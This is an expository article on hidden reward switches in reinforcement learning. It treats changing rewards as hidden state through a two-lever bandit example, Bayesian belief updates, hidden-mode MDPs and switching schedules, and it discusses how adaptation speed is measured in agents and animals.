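# Hidden reward switching in reinforcement learning: changing rewards as hidden state, and how adaptation speed is measured

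## Rewards, hidden state and a two-lever example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In the simplest setting, the rule that turns actions into rewards never changes, but in many experiments the experimenter changes it partway through without signalling this to the agent. Such a change is a hidden reward switch, and the agent can detect it only from the rewards themselves.

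The smallest useful example is a machine with two levers. In mode 1, the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the right lever does so with probability 0.2; otherwise the reward is 0. In mode 2, the two probabilities are swapped. The machine changes mode from time to time, with no visible sign that it has done so.

Suppose each mode is active half the time. An agent that always pulls left earns 0.8 per pull in one mode and 0.2 in the other, so its average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Always pulling right or choosing by coin toss gives the same average. An informed agent, which knows the current mode before each pull (many papers call it an oracle), earns 0.8 per pull. The most an agent can gain by adapting is therefore 0.3 per pull, or 300 over a thousand pulls. Theorists call the running total of an agent's shortfall from the informed agent dynamic regret. An agent that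 isn't told the mode can never gain the full amount, because it needs at least a few low-reward pulls to detect a switch.

Laboratories run experiments like the two-lever machine, mostly with animals. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (Nicoletti and Celani, 2026) analyses data from mice that choose between two ports, one delivering water with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. After each trial the ports trade places with probability 0.02, called the switch probability, so blocks (the stretches between switches) last 50 trials on average. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* uses two actual levers, which deliver rewards with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 and reverse after the mouse has chosen the better one between 10 and 32 times. The arithmetic below assumes that the two-lever machine has the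 first experiment's switch probability, 0.02 per pull.

### States, policies and returns

An action is something the agent can choose to do, here pulling one of the two levers. A state describes the situation in which the agent acts. The machine looks the same at every pull, so it has only one visible state. The reward function gives the reward for each action in each state. With one visible state, it is a list of two numbers, one per lever. The machine has two such lists, and the mode is whichever list is in force.

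States do more work if the levers stand at opposite ends of a corridor. The agent's position is now part of the state, and walking is an action that pays nothing at once but leads to a lever that may pay. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "walk to the left end, then keep pulling". To compare policies the agent needs a measure that counts later rewards too, and that measure is the return:

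G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a payout ten steps away counts about 0.90 times as much as one now. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives a second interpretation of γ, in which the agent behaves as if the interaction had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. For tasks that never end, researchers often use the average reward per step instead. The 0.5 and 0.8 above are such averages.

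The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, which makes the model tractable. The corridor with a single permanent mode is an MDP.

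The same is true of the switching machine if a lamp shows its mode. The two visible states are then lamp 1 and lamp 2, and the lamp changes with probability 0.02 whichever lever the agent pulls. The best policy is to pull left under lamp 1 and right under lamp 2, which earns the full 0.8.

If the lamp is covered, the machine works exactly as before, but the agent sees only part of the state, so the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). When the only hidden part is a mode that changes with fixed probabilities, whatever the agent does, the problem is a hidden-mode Markov decision process, a narrower class of POMDP. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) applies that label to a grid world in which the experimenters replace one rewarded path with another of the same length. The agent knows that a replacement may happen but isn't notified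 when it does.

### From history to belief

An agent that cannot see the mode has to rely on its history of actions and outcomes. On the two-lever machine, each pull adds one of four entries to that history: left or right, rewarded or unrewarded. Ten pulls therefore allow 4¹⁰ histories, a little over a million. That is too many for a separate rule for each, so a practical agent has to compress the history.

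The crudest strategy is to remember only the last pull. Ma and Hermundstad (2024), in *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, study a two-port task of the same family and call this strategy "win-stay, lose-go", because the agent repeats its choice after a payout and changes it after none. If the agent is on the better lever, the lever pays with probability 0.8 and the agent stays. If it is on the worse one, the lever fails to pay with probability 0.8 and the agent leaves. Either way, the next pull is on the better lever with probability 0.8, unless the levers switch in between. Allowing for switches, the agent earns about 0.67 per pull, which is more than half of the way from random choice (0.5) to always pulling the better lever (0.8). The strategy's weakness is that the better lever fails to pay on one pull in five, and the agent then leaves it.

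A slightly more patient agent changes levers only after three unrewarded pulls in a row. It rarely leaves the better lever because of bad luck, and it earns about 0.74.

The thorough way to condense a history is a belief: the probability the agent gives to each possible mode, given what it has seen. With two modes, one number is enough. Let b be the probability of mode 1 before a pull. If the agent pulls left and the lever pays, Bayes' rule gives

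b⁺ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)).

If the lever does not pay, the 0.8 and the 0.2 change places. The mode may also have switched since, so the agent makes a second adjustment before the next pull:

b′ = 0.98b⁺ + 0.02(1 − b⁺).

Suppose an agent has no evidence about the mode, so b = 0.5, and pulls the left lever four times. If the first two pulls are rewarded, its belief in mode 1 rises to 0.79 and then 0.92. If the next two are not, the belief falls to 0.73 and then 0.41, which makes the right lever the better choice. If the machine never switched, the two successes and two failures would cancel out and the belief would return to exactly 0.5. Here it ends lower because the possibility of a switch makes recent pulls count for more than old ones.

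Ma and Hermundstad divide the best possible strategy into an ideal observer, which keeps the belief up to date, and a policy, which chooses an action from the belief. On the two-lever machine, the policy is simply to pull left whenever b is above 0.5 and right whenever it is below. The agent never has to try a lever just to gain information, because the payout probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are symmetric, which makes an unpaid pull on the right exactly as good evidence for mode 1 as a payout on the left. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.1, the two pulls would no longer be equally informative, and an agent might have reason to try the lever that is probably worse, just to learn the mode.

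In principle, a belief contains everything from the history that a best policy can use. But Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* stresses that computing beliefs and the best policy based on them takes far too much computation for most problems. The two-lever machine is manageable because its belief is a single number. The calculation above was also easier because it took the four payout probabilities and the switch probability as known, whereas most agents in experiments start without knowing any of them.

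### How the agents learn

An agent that starts from nothing can keep a value estimate for each lever, a running guess at what a pull on it is worth. (In the corridor, the estimate would be of the return that follows an action in a given position.) After each pull it moves the estimate Q some way towards the reward r it has just received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

The number α is the step size. Suppose the left lever's estimate is 0.8 and a pull gives no reward. With α = 0.1, the estimate drops to 0.72. An agent that instead keeps a plain average of a thousand past pulls has an effective step size of about 0.001, so its estimate hardly moves. Plain averaging therefore works well only if the lever never changes. However, a large constant step size makes the estimate swing with every lucky or unlucky pull.

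The agent learns about a lever only by pulling it. After a long spell in mode 1, its estimate for the right lever is around 0.2. After a switch, the left lever also yields 0.2 on average, so an agent that always picks the lever with the higher estimate can keep pulling the left one for a long time. The usual remedy is exploration, which means choosing at random on a small share of pulls. Exploration also lowers the average reward. An informed agent that picked a lever at random one time in ten would average 0.77 instead of 0.8.

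Learning value estimates directly from rewards is an example of model-free learning. In model-based learning, the agent first uses its experience to estimate the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, then computes a policy from that model. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes these as two alternative ways to use the same samples. On the two-lever machine, a model-free agent might store one number per lever. A model-based agent could store the two modes, their payouts and the switch probability, and use them to calculate a belief about the current mode. But it could also have a bad model, such as one in which the payouts never change.

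When there are too many states for a table, the agent uses a neural network. The output of a feedforward network depends only on its current input. The two-lever machine presents the same input at every pull, so a feedforward network with fixed weights always gives the same output and earns 0.5. It can follow a switch only by changing its weights, which is relearning. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next. If it receives its last action and last reward as inputs, that state can come to serve as a belief, and the network can change levers without changing its weights, which is mode inference. An intermediate option is to include the last few observations or rewards in a feedforward network's input.

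Two learning algorithms appear in many of the experiments. The deep Q-network, or DQN, is value-based. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of every action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN trains by experience replay, storing past steps in a buffer and learning from random samples of them. Replay makes good use of scarce data, but after a switch the agent keeps learning from outdated rewards. If the buffer holds 10,000 pulls and the mode changed 100 pulls ago, 99 per cent of the stored pulls show the old payouts. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update, and it learns from experience that the current policy has just gathered. Both algorithms have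 feedforward and recurrent versions; DRQN is a recurrent form of DQN.

### Why researchers hide the switch

One reason to change an agent's rewards without telling it is practical. Deployed systems meet conditions that shift after training, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counts this "deployment drift" among the engineering realities that a textbook on the subject has to cover. Such a shift may come without warning.

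The other motive is to test whether an agent can still learn. On a fixed task, an agent that has found a good policy can stop learning and lose nothing, so the task cannot test this. This worries researchers who study continual reinforcement learning, where the agent has to keep learning for as long as it runs. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Forager*, point out that the usual test environments are small compared with the agents. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games, needs 128 bytes of working memory, while the original DQN for those games has over 1.7 million adjustable parameters. Switching the rewards is an easy way to make a small environment require new learning repeatedly. It can also expose loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training on changing tasks.

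According to Tang and colleagues, researchers commonly take a finite set of reward functions and switch from one to another after a certain number of steps. The agent typically isn't told the interval, when the switch happens, or which reward functions are in the set. Tang and colleagues say that most researchers use this setup to measure how quickly an agent adjusts to a sudden change it could not foresee, though it could also be treated as a collection of separate tasks.

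To interpret such a measurement, we have to answer three questions. In what sense is the switch hidden state, when the experimenter would more naturally say that the rewards have changed? What difference does it make when the modes occur, in what order, and whether we describe the whole as one task or many? What does a figure for adaptation speed mean?

Adaptation speed is hard to measure, even with two levers. When the mode changes, the win-stay, lose-go agent leaves the bad lever after 1.25 pulls on average, while the agent that waits for three unrewarded pulls in a row takes nearly five. The first agent adapts almost four times as fast by that measure, but it earns less reward, at 0.67 per pull compared with 0.74 for the second.

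## Why a hidden reward switch counts as hidden state

With its lamp covered, the two-lever machine has a hidden state, its mode. The same holds for hidden reward switches in general, by an argument in four steps:

1. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and the reward, and further history adds nothing.
2. After a hidden reward switch, the same action in the same visible state pays differently. The visible state therefore leaves out something that matters.
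3. The mode is what it leaves out. Once we know the mode too, further history again adds nothing, as long as the mode changes by a rule that depends only on what the enlarged state contains.
4. The agent does not see the mode.

The problem is therefore a POMDP. Only the condition on how the mode changes can fail. The two-lever machine meets it because the chance of a switch is 0.02 at every pull, regardless of what happened before.

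### The hidden-mode model

The hidden-mode Markov decision process (HM-MDP) comes from Choi, Yeung and Zhang's *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (1999). The three researchers started from five properties of practical control problems, with elevators as their example:

- The environment has a few modes, each an ordinary MDP. An elevator system might have one mode for the morning rush, one for the evening rush and one for the rest of the day.
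- The controller cannot observe the mode. It can only estimate it from events such as pick-up and drop-off requests.
- The mode changes at random, and the controller has no influence on it. A tea break on the tenth floor alters the traffic however the elevators behave.
- Changes are fairly rare.
- There are far more states than modes, because every combination of elevator positions and requests is a state.

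Rare changes and a surplus of states make learning easier, but the model works without them. Formally, it has eight components:

| Component | Meaning | On the two-lever machine |
|---|---|---|
| Q | the modes | mode 1 and mode 2 |
| S | the visible states | a single state |
| A | the actions | left and right |
| X | the probability x_mn of moving from mode m to mode n | 0.98 to stay, 0.02 to change |
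| Y | the probability y_m(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to s′ after action a in mode m | always 1, as there is only one state |
| R | a random reward with mean r_m(s, a) in mode m | 0.8 and 0.2, or the reverse |
| Π | the starting probabilities of the modes | 0.5 each |
| Ψ | the starting probabilities of the states | 1 |

We can turn an HM-MDP into a POMDP by treating each pair of a mode and a visible state as one hidden state and letting the agent observe only the visible state. The probability of moving from the pair (m, s) to the pair (n, s′) is x_mn × y_m(s, a, s′). With M modes and N visible states, the POMDP has M × N hidden states and N possible observations.

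The converted problem has M × N pairs, but the agent always knows the visible part of the current pair, so its belief only needs a probability for each of the M modes. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) explains this simplification for agents facing an unknown task.

Choi and colleagues also counted the numbers that an agent must learn. With K actions, an HM-MDP has N²MK + M² transition parameters, and a general POMDP of the same size has M²N²K. Their test problem was a road where cars from the left and the right have to share one lane. The controller has 2 actions, which are to let through the left or the right. There are 8 states, given by whether cars are waiting on the left, whether cars are waiting on the right, and which side had the stop signal last. The 3 modes differ in how likely cars are to be waiting on each side. The two counts are

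HM-MDP: 8² × 3 × 2 + 3² = 384 + 9 = 393

POMDP: 3² × 8² × 2 = 1,152.

The HM-MDP needs fewer parameters than a general POMDP because one table of nine numbers describes how the mode changes, whatever the cars are doing. With a general POMDP, the learner has to estimate how the mode behaves separately for every combination of states and actions.

When Choi and colleagues fitted an HM-MDP and a POMDP to simulated traffic, the HM-MDP took less time to fit, and its accuracy improved much faster with more data. On larger problems, with several hundred states and a few modes, fitting the POMDP did not finish in a reasonable time. Their follow-up, *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001), computed policies directly from the hidden-mode structure, which saved several orders of magnitude in time and memory. Solving HM-MDPs exactly is still hard in general. *Multi-Agent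 Informational Learning Processes* (2020) cites a result that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

### When only the reward changes

In the traffic problem, the controller loses 1 whenever a car is waiting, whatever the mode. Only the arrivals differ between modes, so the controller can identify the mode by watching the cars. A hidden reward switch instead changes the rewards and leaves the state transitions the same, so an agent can identify the mode only from the rewards.

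The 1999 learning algorithm would miss such a switch, as its own equations show. For each mode j, it keeps a forward variable α(j), which combines the probability of the states seen so far with the probability that mode j is active. After each step, the algorithm updates it:

α_{t+1}(j) = Σ_i α_t(i) · x_ij · y_j(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The update multiplies the weight of each earlier mode i by the chance of moving from i to j, and then by the probability that mode j would produce the latest change of state. Rewards do not enter. If all modes share the same transitions, y_j is the same number for every j. It scales all the forward variables equally and cancels when we convert them to probabilities p(j), leaving

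p_{t+1}(j) = Σ_i p_t(i) · x_ij.

This applies the switching rule repeatedly without using any experience. On the two-lever machine, an agent that started certain of mode 1 would give it a probability of 0.98 after one pull, about 0.56 after fifty and eventually 0.5, whatever rewards the levers gave. For the same reason, the algorithm's estimate of the switch probability would stay at its starting guess. If the algorithm began with different guesses for each mode's transitions, the probabilities would respond to experience, but only to chance patterns unrelated to the true mode.

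The repair is one more factor, f_j(r_t | s_t, a_t), the probability of the latest reward in mode j:

α_{t+1}(j) = Σ_i α_t(i) · x_ij · y_j(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) · f_j(r_t | s_t, a_t).

The shared transitions still cancel, but f_j does not. On the two-lever machine, f_j is 0.8 or 0.2, and the formula becomes the belief update described earlier. The HM-MDP specifies only the mean reward in each mode, which is enough when every reward is 0 or 1. For other rewards, we also have to assume how widely they vary around the mean.

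Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general version of the negative result. For any method of guessing the current mode from past states and actions, there is an environment with m modes in which the method is right with probability 1/m, no better than chance. The environment they construct for the proof has the same transitions in every mode. They conclude that POMDP methods are inapplicable to their problem. This conclusion is too strong for hidden reward switches, because the history in their proposition leaves out the rewards. On the two-lever machine, an agent that counts unpaid pulls earns 0.74 per pull instead of 0.5.

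The standard POMDP also does not generally let an agent use rewards to infer the state, as Baisero and Amato (2021) point out in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*. Rewards are there to rank behaviours, and an agent may receive them in training but not after deployment. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, had earlier argued for using rewards to update the agent's belief about the state, and found that this could give faster and better solutions on several standard problems.

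To adapt to a hidden reward switch, an agent has to observe the visible state, its previous action and its previous reward at each step. It needs the action because a payout on the left lever and a payout on the right are evidence for opposite modes. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the observation this way for agents that must adapt to an unknown reward function. Tang and colleagues also feed the last action and reward to every learning agent in their switching-reward experiment. Only an agent that adapts by relearning can do without the reward as an input, and only while its training continues.

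An agent that never sees its rewards cannot adapt. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) studies problems in which every reward counts but the agent sees only some of them. If it never sees any, the problem is "hopeless", a term from earlier work meaning that any policy could be the best under some reward function that fits everything the agent has observed. In one experiment, a simulated robot waters plants and can see its reward at a penalty of 0.2 per step. An agent that builds a model of the rewards soon stops checking them, since it has learned which actions are worth taking. This works because the rewards stay the same. After a hidden switch, an agent that had stopped checking would keep acting on the old rewards indefinitely.

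### Switches at fixed intervals

Many experiments switch the rewards after a fixed number of steps, which seems to violate the condition on how the mode changes. If we know only that mode 1 is active, we cannot say how likely a switch is at the next step, because the chance is zero through most of the block and one at the end.

Adding a clock to the hidden state solves this. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, two sets of rewards alternate every 250,000 steps. Let c count the steps since the last switch, from 1 to 250,000. While c is below 250,000, the mode stays the same and c rises by one each step. At 250,000, the mode changes and c returns to 1. What happens next depends only on the current mode and clock, so the condition holds. The hidden part of the state has 2 × 250,000 = 500,000 possible values.

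A full table of transitions between 500,000 hidden-state combinations would have 250 billion entries, but the switching rule that generates them needs only one number, the interval between switches. The size of the hidden state is therefore a poor guide to how hard a switching rule is to learn. Random intervals can also be represented as hidden state, by including a clock and making the probability of a switch depend on the clock's value.

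Theorists use the same construction for environments that repeat on a known cycle. In *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP* (2022), the state includes the position in the cycle, which turns a periodic problem into an ordinary MDP. According to *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), the agent then loses nothing by considering only policies that repeat with the cycle. In these problems the agent knows its position in the cycle. A fixed schedule of reward switches stays hidden only while the agent doesn't know the interval or can't count that far. An agent that knew the 250,000-step interval and could keep count could predict all the other switches after detecting one.

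### Two views of the same change

Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of describing a changing environment. In the "non-stationary function view", parts of the environment depend on time. The reward function is r_t(s, a), where t is the time step, and a task is a stationary MDP that applies for a while, sometimes for only a single step. In the "partially observable view", the rules never change. The reward function is r(s, m, a), where m is the task, an unobserved part of the state that the agent has to form beliefs about. Only the value of m varies. On the two-lever machine, both formulas give the same payout probabilities at every pull.

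Khetarpal and colleagues call the views complementary because they suit different purposes. Time-dependent functions describe the change as the agent experiences it. They also match how researchers describe changing problems in supervised learning and in bandits, which, like the two-lever machine, have actions but no changing visible state. Unobserved state makes the environment a single process with constant rules, so it is easier to analyse whether an algorithm converges. It also highlights related difficulties, such as observations that leave out relevant history. Khetarpal and colleagues use time-dependent functions for most of their review, but use unobserved state for methods that detect the current context and for learning among several agents.

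Min and Russo (2023) warn in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* that the word "stationary" can cause confusion. Bandit researchers call a problem nonstationary if its hidden state can change from one step to the next. In probability theory, a process is stationary if its statistics stay the same over time, even though its value varies. The two-lever machine is therefore a nonstationary bandit whose mode is a stationary process, provided both modes are equally likely at the start.

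### Is the label empty?

A serious objection to treating reward changes as hidden state is that the label is uninformative if it fits every possible change. Suppose an experimenter changes the payouts before every pull, following no pattern. We can still call the pull number a hidden state and write the rewards as r(s, t, a). *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an environment as a function of the whole history, which already allows for rewards that depend on time.

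*A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) shows that the usual definition makes the same bandit both stationary and non-stationary, depending on which hidden variable we write down. In one of its examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Action 2 has a hidden reward probability, which a fresh coin toss sets to either 0 or 1 at every step. Described this way, the reward probabilities keep changing, but the agent would have exactly the same experience if action 2 had a constant reward probability of 0.5. The choice of hidden variable also affects the standard of comparison. An agent that knew the result of each coin toss before acting would average 0.9, while an agent that doesn't know it can never average more than 0.8, however well it learns.

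Their solution is a definition that refers only to rewards the agent could receive. A bandit is stationary if the probabilities of the rewards from any sequence of actions do not depend on when the agent takes those actions. We can apply this test to the two-lever machine. If the agent pulls left twice in a row, both pulls pay with probability

0.98 × 0.34 + 0.02 × 0.16 ≈ 0.34,

where 0.34 is the chance of two payouts if the mode stays the same, and 0.16 the chance if it changes. If a thousand pulls separate the two, the probability falls to 0.25. The timing matters, so the machine is non-stationary. Now raise the switch probability to 0.5. The probability is 0.25 at any distance, and the machine is stationary. It still has a mode, but no history helps the agent predict it.

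The hidden-state label is informative, then, when the agent can infer something about the mode from its history. It is useful when modes also recur and the agent can learn the switching rule. What the agent learned about a mode in an earlier block still applies when that mode returns, and an agent that has learned the rule knows how quickly old evidence goes out of date.

The two-lever machine has both features. An agent that knows the two modes and the switch probability changes levers after at most three unrewarded pulls in a row. Another agent keeps only a value estimate for each lever and updates it with a step size of 0.1. If its estimates are 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right, it needs fourteen unrewarded pulls of the left lever in a row before it prefers the right.

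No description of the changes helps if they have no regularity. Choi and colleagues wrote in 1999 that learning is then "an impossible task". Min and Russo likewise find that strong performance is impossible when an adversary controls the changes, though it is possible in milder environments. Recurring modes are one kind of regularity, but researchers more often assumed that the environment changes slowly enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to keep up. Choi and colleagues noted that such an algorithm keeps no memory of earlier conditions and has to start again when those conditions return.

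*Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) criticizes the general POMDP framework for not exploiting such regularities by itself. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) adds that a hidden state with no built-in structure may make it harder to learn policies that adapt from little data.

Describing a switching environment as a POMDP is useful even when the agent doesn't know the switching rule or the modes in advance. Amiri and Magnússon accept that the environment has the form of a POMDP, but call this merely syntactic because such an agent cannot compute a belief. They are right that it needs the rule and the modes to do so, but the 1999 algorithm can estimate both from data, given the number of modes. They also point out, correctly, that different hidden processes can produce identical observations, so data alone may never identify the true one. But if two models predict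 the same rewards in every situation the agent could face, the same actions are best under both, and the agent doesn't need to know which is true.

Tabular Q-learning ignores the mode and keeps one value estimate for each action in each visible state. Amiri and Magnússon also prove that it converges to the best policy for an average of the modes if the agent gathers its experience with a suitable fixed policy. On the two-lever machine, both levers average 0.5, so this learner ends up with no reason to prefer either.

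The hidden-state description is also less useful when the agent lacks the capacity to use it. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that an agent with limited capacity can have reason to keep learning even if a fixed hidden variable fully describes its environment. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) defines non-stationarity relative to what a particular agent can store. With two levers, the agent needs to store only a single number. But if an agent can remember only one of a thousand reward functions at a time, nearly every switch is new to it, even if the modes recur.

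### Similar problems

A hidden reward switch is easy to confuse with noise, such as when the better lever occasionally gives no reward. Noise doesn't affect later rewards, but a switch lowers that lever's rewards for the rest of the block.

Rewards can also depend on what the agent itself has done. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) uses an office grid world in which one task is to deliver coffee. Entering the office earns a reward only if the agent has already picked up the coffee, so the same step may or may not be rewarded, depending on the agent's history. A reward machine describes such a rule. It is a small automaton whose state changes when certain events occur, such as the agent reaching the coffee. Pairing the machine's state with the visible state makes the rewards Markov again, just as pairing the mode with the visible state does in an HM-MDP.

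In an HM-MDP, the agent has no influence on the mode, so it can only detect a switch and respond to it. In the office, the agent itself causes the change by fetching the coffee, and can plan to do so. If it knows the reward machine, it can also work out the machine's state exactly from its past actions, whereas it can rarely be certain of a hidden mode.

Hyde and Santos infer reward machines from what they call reward conflicts, in which the same action leads from the same state to the same next state but earns a different reward. Their method starts with two machine states and adds more until it can explain every conflict. A hidden reward switch produces the same kind of conflict, so a conflict alone does not show whether the reward depends on what the agent did earlier or on a hidden switch. Repeating the actions helps distinguish the two. If the office gives a reward only after the agent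 has fetched coffee, fetching coffee works every time. With a hidden switch, no sequence of actions reliably brings back an earlier reward mode.

In some environments, the agent's own behaviour affects when the reward changes. In one Forager task, a mushroom species dies out once the agent has eaten 10,000 of its mushrooms, and a new species with a different reward replaces it. This task is not an HM-MDP, because mode changes in an HM-MDP don't depend on the agent's actions. For such cases, Choi and colleagues suggest letting the agent's actions affect the probabilities of moving between modes.

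If a switch also alters the dynamics, the agent may notice it before receiving a different reward. For example, a robot whose wheels start to slip can detect the change from its own movements. The switch still fits the HM-MDP, but the transition probabilities y_j now differ between modes, so the original algorithm can detect the switch.

A goal that appears in the observation is not hidden. As *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) explains, an agent in multi-task reinforcement learning can observe the parameters of its current task, which makes the problem an MDP instead of a POMDP. The two-lever machine with its lamp uncovered is an example.

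## Schedules on which rewards switch

Suppose two machines have the same levers and payouts. On the first, the levers swap payouts after every 50th pull. On the second, they swap after each pull with probability 0.02. Blocks last 50 pulls on average on both machines. An agent that has learned to count pulls can earn the full 0.8 per pull on the first machine, but no agent can on the second. The machines differ only in their schedule, the rule that determines when the mode changes and which mode comes next. A measured adaptation speed means little unless we know the schedule.

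Schedules differ in what causes a switch. Khetarpal and colleagues call a change passive if it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, active if the agent's behaviour causes it, and hybrid if both the agent and outside events contribute to it. Changes in an HM-MDP are passive, as they are in the clear majority of continual reinforcement learning experiments, according to their survey.

Schedules also differ in how the chance of a switch varies within a block. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If L is the length of a block, the hazard at step k is the probability that the block ends there, given that it has lasted that long:

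h(k) = P(L = k) / P(L ≥ k).

An agent can anticipate a switch only if the hazard, the probability of a switch at the current pull given that none has yet occurred in the block, changes over the block. With a fixed period of 50 pulls, the hazard is 0 for 49 pulls and 1 at the 50th. With a constant switch probability and the same mean block length, it is 0.02 at every pull. If every length from 40 to 60 pulls is equally likely, the hazard is 0 up to pull 39, about 0.05 at pull 40, 0.09 at pull 50 and 1 at pull 60.

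| Schedule | When the mode changes | Driver | What an agent can learn about the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | every τ steps | passive | the exact step of each later switch |
| Constant switch probability | with probability p at each step | passive | only the average block length, 1/p |
| Semi-Markov | after a random duration | passive | when in a block a switch is likely |
| One draw per episode | at the start of each episode | fixed distribution | everything, if it sees each episode begin |
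| Slow drift | a little at every step | passive | the trend |
| Agent-caused | after certain behaviour by the agent | active or hybrid | which behaviour causes a switch |
| Single change | once | usually passive | nothing, because the switch never recurs |

### Timing that the agent cannot influence

A fixed period is the most predictable of these schedules for an agent that can keep time, yet most of the researchers Tang and colleagues describe use one to study unforeseen changes. A fixed period tests how an agent reacts to a switch only if the agent has no clock and its memory is too short to span a block.

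With a constant switch probability p, block lengths follow the geometric distribution:

P(L = k) = (1 − p)^(k−1) · p.

Blocks last 1/p pulls on average, but their lengths vary widely. On the two-lever machine, 18 per cent of blocks end within ten pulls and 13 per cent last more than a hundred. The agent can learn p, but the time since the last switch does not help it predict the next one. After a hundred pulls without a switch, the expected wait is still 50 pulls. An agent on the better lever therefore cannot avoid pulling it at least once more after the switch, which loses an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

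Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, doubt that constant switch probabilities suit problems such as elevator control, which Choi and colleagues had used as an example. An elevator controller makes a decision every second or so, while a rush hour lasts for hours. If the average rush hour lasts two hours, a constant switch probability of 1/7,200 per second matches that average but implies that 8 per cent of rush hours end within ten minutes and 14 per cent last more than four hours.

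Hadoux and colleagues instead propose a model in which the environment draws a duration whenever it enters a new mode. A hidden counter then falls by one at each step, and the mode can change only when the counter reaches zero. Any distribution of durations is possible, so the model covers both fixed periods and constant switch probabilities. Hadoux and colleagues also prove that an ordinary HM-MDP can represent the same problem if it has a separate copy of each mode for every possible remaining duration. Their model is therefore much more compact, though no more general in principle.

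The agent's belief now covers the remaining duration as well as the mode. With three elevator modes and a maximum duration of four hours (14,400 seconds), it has up to 3 × 14,400 = 43,200 probabilities. The paper's belief update, like the 1999 algorithm, uses only changes in the visible state, so for hidden reward switches it needs the same extra factor, the probability of the latest reward.

### Anticipation and reaction

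An agent that changes levers immediately after a switch may have reacted very quickly, or it may have predicted the switch. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that requires prediction. An agent moves along a track of seven cells with two food patches three cells apart. Only one patch offers food at a time. The active patch alternates every ten steps, and its reward decays exponentially after each changeover. The agent therefore does best to leave a patch while it still gives a little food, get nothing for three steps, and arrive at the other patch just as its reward peaks.

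Bai and colleagues compared three agents. A standard actor-critic agent, which learns a policy alongside an estimate of its value, did not find this pattern. A second agent, trained with a forward-looking objective, did better but left each patch a few steps too early. The third had the same objective and also received the time as input, encoded as sine and cosine waves of various lengths. Its actions matched the best possible plan over the last hundred steps of training.

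The three agents' only inputs were their position and their last 20 actions, plus the time for the third agent. With fixed weights and no record of recent rewards, the third agent could not have responded to a missing reward, so its perfect timing came from prediction. If the schedule had changed, it would have had to relearn.

The way time is encoded in the input also affects which patterns a network can learn. In a related classification task, Bai and colleagues found that sine and cosine waves let a network predict labels that reversed every ten steps, but worked less well when the task followed a steady trend. Powers of the time (t, t², t³ and so on) worked for the trend but failed for the reversals. An agent that receives the time as input can therefore still miss a regularity if the encoding doesn't suit it.

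Animals anticipate switches too. In the midsession reversal task, one stimulus brings food for the first 40 trials of a session and another for the last 40. Soares, Pinto and Machado (2023), in *Giving time a chance in the midsession reversal task*, report that pigeons make most of their errors around trial 40, both before and after the reversal. The early errors are a sign of anticipation, since slow reactions could explain only the later ones. *Midsession Reversal Task with Variable Trial Spacings* cites earlier work that found the same behaviour in starlings and, more rarely, rats. It also notes that an animal preparing for the next rewards may neglect the current ones.

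Experimenters can check whether animals anticipate a switch by changing the pause between trials. In earlier tests that Soares and colleagues describe, doubling the pause made pigeons switch choices after half as many trials, as expected if they were tracking elapsed time. Halving the pause did not have the opposite effect. Soares and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar cues in the test had shifted the birds' sense of time.

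Another check is to change when the switch happens. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) show flexibility and individuality in within-session reversal learning tasks* reports an experiment on kea, a species of parrot, in which the reversal came either at midsession or at a shifted point. The birds performed about as well in both cases. They mostly chose the previously rewarded stimulus on the first trial after a reversal, then changed over within a few trials, which suggests they were reacting to the switch.

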